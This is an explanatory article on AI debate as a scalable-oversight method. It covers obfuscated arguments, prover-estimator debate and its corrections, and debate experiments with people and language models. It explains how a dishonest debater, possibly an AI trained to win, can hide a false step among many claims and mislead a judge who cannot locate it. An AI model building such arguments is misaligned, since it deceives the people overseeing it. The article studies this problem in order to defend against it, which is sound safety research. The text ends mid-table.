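In *recursive debate*, A splits his claim into a few subclaims that together imply it. B picks one to attack, A splits that one, and they repeat this until the disputed claim is small enough for a person to judge. If A makes ten subclaims in each of six rounds, the full argument would have a million claims at the lowest level, but A states only 60 claims and the person judges one.

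*Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of experiments at OpenAI in late 2019, gives a small example. The dishonest side claims there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight, and says five of them are no bigger than 10. The honest side counts only four (2, 3, 5 and 7), so it attacks that subclaim. The dishonest side then says there are two primes between 5 and 10. The honest side attacks again, and the judge only has to see that 7 is the only one.

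The honest side wins because it can count the primes itself, so it knows in each round which subclaim is wrong. It may lose when it can't work out which one is wrong.

### A thousand possible factors

Suppose A claims that 830,407 is prime. It is 823 × 1,009, but neither debater knows these factors. Both know that the number is composite because they have run Miller–Rabin. Every composite number has a factor above 1 that is no bigger than its square root, which here is about 911, so A can defend his claim by arguing that no number from 2 to 999 divides 830,407. He splits this range into ten intervals (2 to 99, 100 to 199, and so on) and says that none of them contains a factor.

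Nine of the ten subclaims are true. B knows that one is false but has to guess which. If he picks 800 to 899, A splits it into ten shorter intervals, and if B then picks 820 to 829, A splits that into single numbers. After three rounds, the judge divides 830,407 by the number B reached. She finds a factor only if B guessed right every time, which happens once in 1,000 debates if he guesses at random. In the other 999, she sees that A's last claim is true and declares him the winner.

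B can use a computer to try every possible factor of a number this small in an instant. But if the number is a 270-digit product of two primes of similar size, A needs about 135 rounds to narrow the range to a single number, and B's chance of guessing right every time is about one in 10¹³⁵. B can't do much better without factoring the number, since a reliable method for choosing which interval to attack would give him the factor one digit at a time. He may know roughly where factors tend to lie, but A can choose the boundaries so that each interval seems equally likely to contain one.

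A doesn't know the factor either. In AI debate the two debaters are usually copies of one system, so if A knew where the flaw was, B probably would too. A's case is therefore an *obfuscated argument*, with a few wrong steps among too many for either side to search.

### The debates at OpenAI

AI researchers already knew that, in theory, the honest side's best move might be too hard to compute, but they began to take the problem more seriously after OpenAI ran debates in which people played the parts of AI systems. The debaters knew a good deal of physics, but the judges, whom the team hired online, did not. To qualify, a judge had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong.

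The questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*. One asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes.

Free-form debates were unreliable even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and changed the meaning of terms such as "the iceberg", which could include the air bubble or leave it out. The team responded by making the debates recursive and adding cross-examination.

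They also deducted a small part of a debater's score whenever he chose which claim to pursue. Barnes explained in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI research, that an honest debater who keeps pursuing a real mistake will eventually reach it and recover the lost points, while a dishonest debater who attacks a sound argument never will. This rule works only if the honest debater knows where the mistake is. In the factoring debate, B would lose points in every round and still lose the debate.

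*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that dishonest debaters could often build arguments with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. One example is a question about a ball attached to a pole by a string, to which the dishonest answer is "It speeds up". In a common version of this puzzle, the string winds round the pole and shortens as the ball circles. If we ignore gravity and friction, the ball's speed stays the same, because the string always pulls at right angles to the ball's motion. But a dishonest debater can compare the ball to a skater who spins faster as she pulls in her arms, and support this with dozens of claims about forces and rotation. His opponent may be sure from the right-angle argument that the conclusion is false, but still not know which of those claims to attack.

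Barnes and Christiano found it unclear, at every early branch of the dishonest arguments, which half contained the mistake. One reader noticed that the honest debater in the ball example doubted each part equally, as a person would if they knew only that the conclusion was false.

Barnes and Christiano also described how to construct such arguments. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if his answer is right and about 50 percent likely to be true if his answer is wrong. He argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies his answer, then defends each of these claims in the same way.

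We can see why this works by using formal logic. Suppose A wants to defend a false claim F. He picks a statement P that nobody can settle, such as "digit number 10³⁰ of pi is even", and claims:

1. P is true.
2. If P is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these two claims is false. The first is false if the digit is odd, and the second is false if the digit is even, because P is then true and F is not. B is certain that F is false but can only guess which claim to attack. If he attacks the first, A picks another unsettled statement, Q. He claims that Q implies P, and that if Q implies P, then P is true. Again, if P is false, exactly one of the two new claims is false. Each round halves B's chance of having attacked the false claim every time, so after ten rounds it is one in 1,024. A judge is unlikely to accept an argument about physics that depends on the digits of pi, so a real debater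 has to find subclaims that sound relevant.

Barnes and Christiano had no solution. They concluded that we may be able to trust a long argument only if a random search would probably find a flaw when the argument is wrong, either because the argument is short enough or because it stays correct unless many of its steps are wrong. They believed that many important decisions cannot be justified by either kind of argument. In complexity terms, this is much weaker than the 2018 result, in which debaters with unlimited computation can settle any problem in PSPACE. Efficient debaters can settle only problems in *MA*, where a prover can write out a complete proof of manageable length and an efficient, randomised judge can check it.

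The evidence for this is a handful of worked examples. Barnes told Filan that the team had written several such arguments and looked them over, but "we haven't robustly experimentally shown" that debaters can do this in general. When a reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws, the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically. The debates make it plausible that a skilled person can baffle an equally skilled opponent on a tricky physics question, but they don't measure how often this would happen.

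### Why the judge can't reject every long argument

The judge could reject any argument that the other debater calls flawed, even if that debater can't point to the flaw. But a dishonest debater could say the same about an honest argument, which can also be long. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of one honest physics argument and already had about 30 claims. The judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure to side with the honest debater on the smallest claims, which they thought was probably too much to ask. If an argument needs 60 claims to be true and the judge is independently 99 percent sure of each, the judge should be only 55 percent sure of the conclusion.

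Checking a few steps won't help her much. Suppose an honest argument has 1,000 correct steps, and a dishonest one has 999 correct steps and one wrong step. If she checks ten steps of the dishonest argument at random, she will find nothing wrong 99 percent of the time. To have a 95 percent chance of catching the error, she would have to check 950 steps.

If a judge accepts arguments whose flaw nobody can locate, she gives up soundness, and if she rejects them, she gives up completeness. Barnes made a similar point in the online discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Barnes had always thought of obfuscation as a problem of completeness, because a judge can protect herself by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. But the judge would also ignore honest arguments that look the same, which would make debate much less useful.

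The honest debater could try to persuade the judge that the two arguments differ. In the factoring case he probably can. He can present the compositeness test along with a proof that it works, and the dishonest side can reply that the proof has a mistake somewhere. But Barnes and Christiano acknowledge that the judge may see that a mistake in a short proof would be much easier to find than a factor of a huge number. (The honest side could also write out a full transcript of the test, as in doubly-efficient debate.)

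This is harder to do in physics. Barnes told Filan that a dishonest argument about mechanics might look fishy to her because arguments from energy are usually simpler. A debater develops this kind of hunch by solving many problems, and may be unable to justify it to a judge who hasn't. Barnes said she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like in quantum physics.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a way for B to show that A is bluffing. B multiplies two primes he chose and gives the product to a copy of A that hasn't seen the debate. He then asks whether the product has a factor in an interval that he knows contains one of the primes. If the copy says no, B can disprove the answer by producing the prime.

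This requires B to make up problems whose answers he knows and that A can't tell from the real one. For some problems, that is as hard as solving them. Bitcoin miners, for example, look for an input that a scrambling function turns into a number starting with many zeros, and nobody knows a shortcut for producing such an input. One reader pointed out that the copy of A could also answer "I don't know". That answer would count against A only if the judge knew that the two problems were about equally hard, and the researchers had no useful way to formalise this.

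### Why informed senders don't have this problem

In an economist's disclosure game, A could not make his argument about 830,407. He would have to show that no number from 800 to 899 is a factor, which is false, and hard evidence can't prove a false claim.

Even if A could make false claims, a logically omniscient B would know which one to attack. He could deduce the factor 823 from the number itself, so he would pick 800 to 899, then 820 to 829, then 823, and win every debate instead of one in 1,000. The insurer who could disprove any inflated figure for the car had the same advantage.

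An economist could remove this advantage by making each possible factor a separate state and giving B a signal that rules out only "prime". B would then have to guess, as he does in the recursive debate, but the model would treat 830,407 the same as a number too long for anyone to factor.

### How common are obfuscated arguments?

Barnes has suggested the problem may be less common than the 2020 debates made it seem. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's protocol, she wrote that her recipe might not work for every false claim, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge fits together. She also thought the honest debaters might have used poor tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. For the ball, the honest side could offer the right-angle argument, a filmed experiment and a computer simulation. The dishonest side would then have to persuade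 the judge that all three had flaws he couldn't locate.

A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gave another reason for hope. An obfuscated argument has to spread the chance of error thinly over many claims, which is easy with factors but may often be difficult elsewhere, and a liar who tries it may soon contradict himself. The reply was that weaker forms of obfuscation are common. If someone asks for the best plan, A may offer one while knowing that more work would find a better one. In most such cases the judge can give B more computation and see whether the result changes. Factoring is different because B usually makes no visible progress until he finds a factor.

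On the other side, Barnes thinks it is easy to find knowledge that has no short and robust argument behind it. She cites Christiano's example of a system that learns to translate without seeing any translations. Its reasons for choosing a word may be spread across everything it has read, so it can be right but unable to prove it to a judge. She adds that such cases may be relatively rare.

Obfuscation can also arise without any plan to deceive. Brown-Cohen and Irving describe a programmer who puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but a reviewer can't easily say where, and the programmer probably doesn't know either.

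Even if such arguments are rare in ordinary discussion, they could be common in AI debate, because training rewards whatever wins. The risk depends on whether a debater with a false claim can find an obfuscated argument when he needs one. A reply under the 2020 post suggested that AI systems might be better at this than people, who don't seem to have a natural talent for it. Because the tactic emerged in debates between people, Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider it "a likely attractor state in some settings", meaning that training may drift towards it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026) still treats the problem as a major obstacle for earlier work on debate.

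Later experiments haven't settled the matter. Irving wrote in 2025 that they were too underpowered to detect the problem. Barnes wanted experiments with well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and thought researchers should ask whether the judges are almost always right, rather than whether they do significantly better than a baseline.

In the same discussion, Jacob Pfau suggested a test in which the debaters, but not the judge, see a textbook's proof of a theorem and argue about whether it uses a certain other theorem. The dishonest side can present a different proof that is also correct, so the honest side has to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally choose. Pfau thought it unclear what independent evidence would look like in this test. Brown-Cohen and Irving's own protocol instead lets B say how doubtful he finds each subclaim without having to pick the false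 one.

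## Prover–estimator debate: probabilities in place of answers

In the recursive debate about 830,407, B had to choose an interval to attack in each round, and he lost if he chose one without a factor. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead have B estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true. A, who wrote the subclaims, then has to say where B's probabilities are wrong. If neither debater can find the flaw, A can't do this reliably and gains almost nothing by arguing.

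The protocol dates from June 2025, and its inventors corrected an error in the main theorem in July 2026. The correction changed the definition of stability and the computing resources the protocol requires, so accounts from 2025 are partly out of date.

### How a debate runs

In this protocol A is the *prover* and B is the *estimator*. A first answers the question "yes" or "no", and B gives the probability that the right answer is "yes". A random draw that neither side controls turns this probability into a "yes" or a "no", and A earns a small opening reward if it matches his answer. Each round then has six steps:

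1. A says whether B's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. A splits the claim into q subclaims. Both sides have already agreed on a rule for combining the answers, such as "the claim holds if every subclaim does".
3. B gives probabilities for the answers to the subclaims, including how the answer to one affects the others.
4. A random draw picks answers according to B's probabilities, and the rule combines them into a single result, 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no".
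5. The verifier compares this result with B's earlier probability and pays A.
6. A picks a subclaim, which becomes the current claim.

In the last round, a person's answer replaces the draw. A copy of A that hasn't seen the debate supplies the details for the person to judge, so A can't adjust them to suit the dispute.

The payment in each round is

weight × a × (m − p),

where p is B's earlier probability and m is the result. The number a is 1 if A said "too low", −1 if he said "too high" and 0 if he said "about right". B receives the opposite amount.

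Suppose B gave the current claim a probability of 0.9, but his probabilities for the subclaims make it true in only 60 percent of draws. On average, A earns 0.3 times the weight if he said 0.9 was too high, and loses the same amount if he said it was too low. If B's probabilities for the claim and subclaims agree, A's average payment is zero either way. B therefore loses money only when he contradicts himself or a person contradicts him, and A predicted the direction.

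### One flaw among ten subclaims

Suppose A falsely claims that a number is prime and defends the claim with the interval argument. One of his ten subclaims is false, and neither debater has any idea which. B has run Miller–Rabin, so he gives "prime" a probability of 0. He then says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be false, so he gives each a 0.9 probability of being true.

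It matters that he links the subclaims, because if he treated them as independent, all ten would be true in 35 percent of draws, and A could exploit the contradiction with his earlier estimate of 0.

Now A picks a subclaim. Nine times in ten it is true, so B's 0.9 is wrong by 0.1. A splits it into ten smaller intervals. B thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the flaw is in one of them, so he spreads that chance evenly and gives each smaller subclaim a probability of 0.99. His error on a true subclaim is now 0.01, and after another round it is 0.001.

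A can't collect even these small amounts on average. Suppose a person judges the first subclaim he picks, and he always says that B's probability is too low. He gains 0.1 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false:

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

If he always says "too high", the signs reverse and the average is still zero. In recursive debate, the same argument won 999 of every 1,000 debates.

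If A knew where the flaw was, he would do much better. He would pick the false subclaim, say that 0.9 was too high, and gain 0.9. The protocol therefore has to ensure that B can use whatever A knows.

### What an honest prover earns

Suppose instead that the number is prime and all ten subclaims are true, but B gives the same probabilities as before. A can then gain 0.1 every time by picking any subclaim and saying that 0.9 is too low.

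So the honest prover earns more than the dishonest one, but the difference shrinks tenfold with each round. After three rounds, an honest A gains 0.001 in every debate. A dishonest A also gains 0.001 in 999 debates out of 1,000, but loses 0.999 in the remaining one. An observer would need to watch about 3,000 debates to have a 95 percent chance of seeing such a loss.

How fast the difference shrinks depends on the rule that combines the subclaims. An argument is *ρ-stable* if errors of at most ε in B's probabilities for the subclaims change the claim's probability by at most ρ × ε. In the example, errors of 0.1 moved the claim's probability from 1 to 0, so ρ is 10.

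Brown-Cohen and colleagues compensate by making each round's weight ρ times that of the round before. For example, A splits a true claim into two subclaims, both of which must hold, so ρ is 2. Two rounds are followed by a person's judgement, with weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1. If B lies and gives the main claim a probability of 0, he can give each subclaim 0.5, and each half of the chosen subclaim 0.75, without contradicting himself.

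If B abandons the lie in the first round, A catches an error of 1 with a weight of 1/4. If he abandons it in the second, A catches an error of 0.5 with a weight of 1/2. If he never abandons it, the person's answer reveals an error of 0.25 at full weight. B's penalty is the error times its weight, which is 1/4 in each case. His lie also denied A the opening reward of 1/8, so B loses 1/8 overall by lying.

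In general, with d rounds, an initial error of e costs B at least

(1/ρ^d − 1/ρ^(d+1)) × e.

He therefore does best to tell the truth, and an honest A is sure of an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1).

### Which arguments are stable

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives the example of an AI system that claims most papers in a field support a statistical assumption. Suppose there are 600 papers and 400 support it. At least 100 of the 400 would have to be wrong to remove the majority. B can therefore make the claim false in a given share of draws by making each supporting paper false in a quarter of that share, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, a single mistake removes the majority and ρ is 50.

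A conjunction of q true claims has ρ = q for the same reason. But when A correctly says that a conjunction with only one false part is false, ρ is only 1, because B would have to doubt that part as much as he doubts the conclusion.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that stability is a natural requirement for fuzzy questions. They compare it to the common practice of dropping each study in turn from a scientific review to see whether the conclusion changes. A programmer could meet the requirement by supplying many overlapping tests, so that the case for his code still holds if B doubts any one of them.

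### The correction of July 2026

The 2025 preprint defined stability using *conditional* probabilities, which are B's probabilities for each subclaim given the answers drawn for the earlier ones. It required the claim's probability to be within ε/2 of the truth whenever all of these were within ε. The corrected definition uses *marginal* probabilities, which measure how often each subclaim comes out true over all the draws.

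Suppose A has ten pieces of evidence, all true, and his claim holds if more than half of them are true. If B gives each piece a 0.1 probability of being false, independently of the others, then five or more come out false in only about 0.16 percent of draws. The claim fails only in those draws, so the argument looks very stable.

But B can correlate his doubts by giving a 20 percent chance that five of the ten pieces, chosen at random, are all false, and an 80 percent chance that all ten are true. Each piece then has a 90 percent chance of being true, so its marginal error is only 0.1, but the conclusion's probability falls to 80 percent. Under the corrected definition, ρ is therefore 2. The old definition did not cover this estimator, because if one piece is false, he gives each of the others only about a 56 percent chance of being true.

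Jiawei Li, Zhiyang Xun and Lijie Chen fixed the error, and later wrote *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* with Brown-Cohen.

The 2025 definition required errors to shrink by half on their way up to the main claim (ρ = 1/2). Under the corrected definition, no argument whose conclusion could change can meet that requirement, because B can always doubt a decisive set of subclaims all at once, so ρ can't be below 1. Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 post explained stability by saying that an estimator who believes each subclaim with 90 percent probability should believe the main claim with, say, 95 percent, but that explanation no longer holds either.

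### Probabilities that pass for the truth

In the ten-interval example, B only had to spread his doubt evenly. In most arguments, some subclaims look more suspicious than others, and if A can tell which ones, B's probabilities have to reflect the difference. Brown-Cohen and colleagues formalize this requirement with a version of *outcome indistinguishability*, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2021.

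Take a large number of questions. For each one, we write down the true answers to A's subclaims, and then a second list of answers drawn from B's probabilities. A *test* is any short computation, with help from A, that looks at the question, B's probabilities and one of the two lists, and returns a number between −1 and 1. B's probabilities are indistinguishable from the truth if, for every such test f,

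|average of f on the true answers − average of f on B's draws| < δ,

where δ is a small number.

For example, a test might return 1 if the third subclaim is false and 0 otherwise. If the flaw is equally likely to be in any of the ten intervals, the test's average result is 0.1 for both lists. A test that could factor the number would tell the lists apart, because B's draws usually put the flaw in the wrong interval. But A can't run that test. So B doesn't need to know the truth, as long as A can't tell his probabilities from it.

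A's payoff in each round is a test of this kind, so B can keep A's average payoff in any round below 2δ, whatever subclaims A chooses.

The theorem concerns what training rewards on average over many questions. On a particular question, B may give a false subclaim a probability of 0.9, and a dishonest A may win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can't always tell which debater is right.

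### Forecasters who know nothing

Economists have studied a similar problem in testing forecasters. A weather forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on about 70 percent of the days when he says 70 percent, and likewise for his other forecasts. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can become calibrated in the long run by choosing his forecasts partly at random and adjusting them to his record. Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2003 that an ignorant forecaster can also pass any other test with high probability, as long as the test reliably passes anyone who knows the true probabilities.

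The test can't expose a charlatan, which is a problem for someone hiring a forecaster but helps the honest side in prover–estimator debate. In the debate, B is the ignorant forecaster and A is the tester, and B is safe from a dishonest A as long as B passes the test.

In *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra (2009) studied forecasters with limited computation. They found a test that runs quickly but that an ignorant forecaster can pass reliably only by solving a hard computational problem. Suppose rainy and dry days spell out a 270-digit product in binary, and the days that follow spell out its smaller factor. Once the days have passed, a test can check the factor and fail anyone who gave that sequence almost no chance. A forecaster who knows the coming weather passes easily, but an ignorant one would have to factor the number.

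The debate theorem is compatible with this result because it allows B's computation to grow exponentially with the number of answers he forecasts in one round. Spelling out the smaller factor would take about 450 answers, and with that many, the theorem would allow B far more computation than he needs to factor the number by trying every divisor.

### The theorem and its costs

Theorem 6.1 combines the two halves of the argument. Let x be a question of length n, L(x) the right answer, A(x) the prover's answer and V the prover's total reward.

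**Completeness.** Suppose that A has a strategy that answers every subclaim correctly on all but a fraction γ of questions, and that the argument is ρ-stable on all but a fraction γ. Then on all but a fraction 2γ of questions, an honest A can earn an average reward of

E[V] ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1)

against any B, however much B computes.

**Soundness.** For every strategy of A and every η above zero, there is an estimator B for which the average reward over all questions is

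E[V] < Pr[A(x) = L(x)] / ρ^(d+1) + η.

This B needs O(q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²) steps, and may consult A at any of them.

With ρ = 2 and three rounds, an honest prover can earn 0.0625. A prover who answers a tenth of the questions wrongly earns less than 0.05625 + η, so the honest prover can earn more if η is small enough. An honest prover may fail to earn his reward if his true argument is unstable, but instability doesn't help a prover with a false argument, because soundness doesn't depend on stability.

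Theorem 6.2 turns this into a prediction about training. It applies to a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which A commits to a strategy first and B then chooses his best response. If the conditions for completeness hold on nearly all questions, A is wrong on less than a fraction 5ε of questions, where ε measures how often those conditions fail and how far the players are from their best strategies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that developers could tell from A's average reward whether training had worked. Because B needs to keep up with A's current strategy, they recommend updating B several times for each update of A.

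The factor q × 2^(3q) is 128 for two subclaims per round and about 10.7 billion for ten. It grows so fast because B has to give a probability for every combination of answers, and there are 4 for two subclaims and 1,024 for ten.

Suppose we want A to be wrong on fewer than 5 percent of questions, with ten subclaims in each of three rounds, ρ = 2 and questions of 1,000 binary digits. Then η must be 0.000625, and the bound is about 2.5 × 10²⁰ steps if we ignore the constant hidden in the O. The full argument has only 1,000 claims at its lowest level, so B would do far better to check them all.

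The comparison improves with more rounds, because the number of claims grows tenfold with each round while the bound grows a little over fourfold. But the bound doesn't fall below the number of claims until the debate has 53 rounds. The bound comes from a proof and may be far too pessimistic for a trained estimator. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems written for the 2025 version, includes the problem of removing one of the bound's factors or showing that the bound is tight.

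### An estimator built from the answers

The proof of soundness fixes A's strategy and then constructs B. At first, B gives every combination of answers equal probability. If A could run a test that separates B's draws from the true answers by δ or more, we adjust B's probabilities to narrow the gap, then look for another test. The adjustments follow *online gradient descent*, a standard optimisation method with a known limit on how many adjustments such a process can take. Halving δ takes about four times as many adjustments.

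Each adjustment becomes a short piece of B's program, and the program may call A. The finished program contains no list of true answers and is small enough to run.

But building the program requires the true answers, both to find each test and to decide how to adjust the probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that the procedure cannot be run, because getting those answers would take exponential computation. The theorem proves that a good estimator exists and limits its size, but doesn't show how to find one. Developers would have to train B on the rewards from debates and hope that B learns to estimate as well as the one in the theorem. UK AISI suspects that the exponential construction is unavoidable and asks for a proof, a counterexample or a natural assumption that would make it faster.

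### A prover who can answer every subclaim

Completeness also assumes that an honest A knows, without B's help, the answer to every subclaim in his argument. He doesn't have to hold a proof of each answer, whereas an economist's sender with hard evidence would.

This condition can conflict with stability. Suppose A truthfully says that a 270-digit number is prime and uses the interval argument. He knows from the Miller–Rabin test that no interval contains a factor, so he knows every answer. But all ten subclaims must be true in each of 135 rounds, and his guaranteed reward is only 1/10¹³⁶.

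If he truthfully says that the number is composite, one interval containing a factor is enough and ρ is 1. But he then has to know which interval that is, so he must factor the number first.

A third argument avoids both problems. A can claim that each of the roughly 1,300 multiplications in the Miller–Rabin test is correct, then halve the list in each of eleven rounds. He can answer every subclaim by doing the arithmetic. Since ρ is 2, his guaranteed reward is 1/4,096, which is small but not hopeless. But the judge must already accept that the test works, and the transcript protocol could settle the same question.

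The honest prover also has to notice where B's probabilities are furthest from the truth, and UK AISI asks whether the proof could require less accuracy from him. It also proposes aiming for honesty instead of correctness. Current theorems guarantee nothing when a problem has no answer that A can find, whereas a protocol for honesty would get A to give his best guess. UK AISI tentatively defines A as honest if no small computation with access to A is much better than chance at telling his correct arguments from his incorrect ones.

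### Sampling subclaims without estimating them

The October 2026 successor, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, removes the estimator that nobody can construct. A still splits the claim but now states an answer for each subclaim. B then picks one at random, using weights he can calculate.

The weights come from another definition of ρ. We give each subclaim a weight of zero or more, so that every set of subclaims whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible total weight of all the subclaims is ρ. Researchers in query complexity, a branch of computer science that counts how many pieces of an input an algorithm has to read, call this quantity *fractional block sensitivity*. In the example with 600 papers, each of the 400 supporting papers gets a weight of 1/100, so the total is 4.

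If the total weight exceeds a limit ρ that both sides agreed on beforehand, A loses for making too delicate an argument. Otherwise, B picks each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. If A's claim is false, A's false answers must form one of the sets with a weight of at least 1, so B picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ. After d rounds, B has caught the lie with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

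With ρ = 4 and three rounds, this is at least one debate in 64, and about 190 debates give a 95 percent chance of catching a liar. The guarantee holds for each question, whereas the 2025 protocol's holds only on average over many. Honesty is also each side's best strategy, whatever the other does. B doesn't have to know which answers are false, and he doesn't need more computation than A to estimate their probabilities. He does have to calculate the weights, which is easy for a vote or a conjunction but may involve up to 2^q sets for a complicated rule.

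The paper also proves that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as an oracle, with no knowledge of how people reach their answers. If each lowest-level claim depends on a different question to people, and ρ is the same at every split, B and the judge together must ask at least 0.9 × ρ^d questions to be right with probability 95 percent. This count includes B's own predictions of what a person would say. The minimum is 58 for the 64-to-1 case above, but 900 for three rounds of ten-part conjunctions, which contain only 1,000 questions. The bound also applies to the transcript protocol, where the judge asks a person only one question, because B has to go through the whole computation.

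The October protocol still needs an honest A who can answer every subclaim.

### Objections to the 2025 protocol

In her comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Beth Barnes praised the formal work but said it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She didn't think the protocol solved the examples from the 2020 debates, and she found the paper's title, which is unchanged in the July 2026 version, a bit misleading. Irving replied that he agreed with her first comment and pointed to plans for more experiments.

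Thomas Kwa asked which claims might have no stable argument. Barnes answered that, as she understood the definition, the error in a claim had to be smaller than the largest error in its subclaims. That excluded any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be right.

After the correction, such arguments are no longer excluded, but A's guaranteed reward for making them can be very small. If a conjunction has 64 parts and A halves it in each of six rounds, his guaranteed reward is 1/128. If he makes ten subclaims in each of six rounds and all million claims at the bottom must be true, it is 1/10,000,000. Her objection therefore still applies to long arguments. She also said that what matters is how quickly a debate provides evidence about who is dishonest, which the corrected theory measures with ρ^d.

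Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 answer was for A to support each step with many independent pieces of evidence, if it can, and take a majority vote, so that a few errors won't change the result. They already warned that someone has to establish the independence by other means. Ten studies that share a faulty data set can all make the same mistake, and the vote will then confirm it.

This answer fails once the definition is corrected for conjunctions. Suppose a claim has q parts and a large vote decides each one. B can doubt one part at a time, making half of that part's evidence false together, and ρ comes to about 2q, compared with q without the votes. Voting helps when errors are independent, but the corrected definition lets B link his doubts however he likes. UK AISI's question about which kinds of independence could ensure stability therefore needs a new answer, probably one that limits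 how far B can link his doubts.

UK AISI also expects most real arguments to have at least one unstable step. For instance, A may have to interpret a vague question before he offers any evidence, and a mistake there would ruin everything that follows. The 2025 theorems assume that everyone, including B, knows about such steps. UK AISI suggests that accidental mistakes may do less damage than deliberate ones, so a protocol that only had to prevent deliberate mistakes might need less stability.

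In his reply to Kwa's question, Irving added that A must know the answers to A's own subclaims. Otherwise A could rewrite a problem as polynomials over a finite set of numbers, as Shamir's method does, and produce any amount of apparently independent evidence that A couldn't evaluate. The corrected theorem keeps this requirement.

A commenter, Gurkenglas, asked what happens when A knows where the flaw is but B doesn't. Irving replied that the two are meant to be the same model or similar ones, with access to the same methods. If B can also see A's reasoning or the text A has read, A shouldn't be able to hide things from B. Irving accepted that the protocol fails if A is much stronger or very different. The corrected theorem has the same weakness, since it constructs B by letting B consult A. The October protocol avoids this weakness because B's chance of picking a false subclaim is at least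 1/ρ even if A knows which ones are false.

None of the protocols answers Charlie Steiner's question about what happens if people are systematically biased, for example by rating cheerful claims as more probable. A chooses the subclaims, so he could steer the debate towards questions where human answers contradict each other. B would then have to disagree with the person or contradict himself, and would lose either way. Irving replied that such a bias could make it unsafe even to examine every branch, without the shortcut debate provides. He called this a big issue and hoped that some protocols could resist certain kinds of error. UK AISI's list of open problems still includes whether the estimator could block questions that exploit human bias.

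## Experiments with debaters who hold a text and debaters who must solve a problem

Debate experiments with people and with language models have given the debaters different kinds of advantage over the judge. In some, only the debaters can see a picture or a story, so they hold evidence as the car seller holds his inspection report. In others, everyone has the same problem and the debaters are better at solving it. Debate has usually helped judges who can't see the story, but the results are mixed when the judge can see everything the debaters see.

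### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

According to Quanta Magazine, language models were too weak to debate in 2018, so *AI safety via debate* tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole picture. One claimed the right digit and the other a wrong one, and they took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, a small program that had learned to recognise digits from a few random pixels. The judge named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time from six random pixels and 88.9 percent of the time from six pixels revealed in a debate, although half of those came from the debater trying to mislead it. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2 and 85.2 percent.

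A pixel is hard evidence because a debater can choose which one to reveal but can't change its brightness. Like an informed sender, each debater could also see where the rival's claim didn't fit the picture, and chose each pixel with a search program that tested how the judge would react.

### Quoting a story the judge hasn't read

Many later experiments use QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. Julian Michael described the usual design in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*. The debaters read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words, and each argues for one of two answers. The judge hasn't read the story and would be right half the time by guessing. For comparison, the researchers also test *consultancy*, in which the judge hears a single adviser who is equally likely to defend the right or the wrong answer.

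In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that one or two turns of argument between people didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy on these questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Michael and colleagues, reported more success with longer debates. Human judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate between people and 74 percent after consultancy. Debate was no longer effective when OpenAI's GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

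Khan and colleagues got good results with language models a year later, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). After debates between models, human judges were right 88 percent of the time, and weaker language models acting as judges were right 76 percent of the time. Without any help, they scored 60 and 48 percent. Judges were also more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

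In these experiments, a program checks each quotation against the story and marks the genuine ones. The mark shows that the words appear in the story, but not what they mean. Suppose the question is whether a captain sank his own ship, and the dishonest debater quotes the captain's confession. The honest debater only has to read on and quote the next page, where the captain admits that he lied to protect his son. Without the check, a dishonest debater could invent a confession, and the judge would have only the debaters' conflicting claims about whether it was in the story.

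### The same protocols without a hidden text

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran debates on 128 questions from each of nine tasks, with two possible answers to each question. In three tasks, the debaters saw an article that helped answer the question, but the judge did not. Five tasks had no article and covered mathematics, coding, logic, science and general knowledge. In the last task, the debaters and the judge saw the same image. Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters, and four models served in turn as the judge.

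Judges did better with debate than with consultancy in all three kinds of task. But Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy is easy to beat, because the adviser is wrong half the time. The table compares judges who hear a debate with the same judges answering alone without the article, which is a harder baseline to beat.

| Judge | Debaters have an article | Nobody has an article |
|---|---|---|
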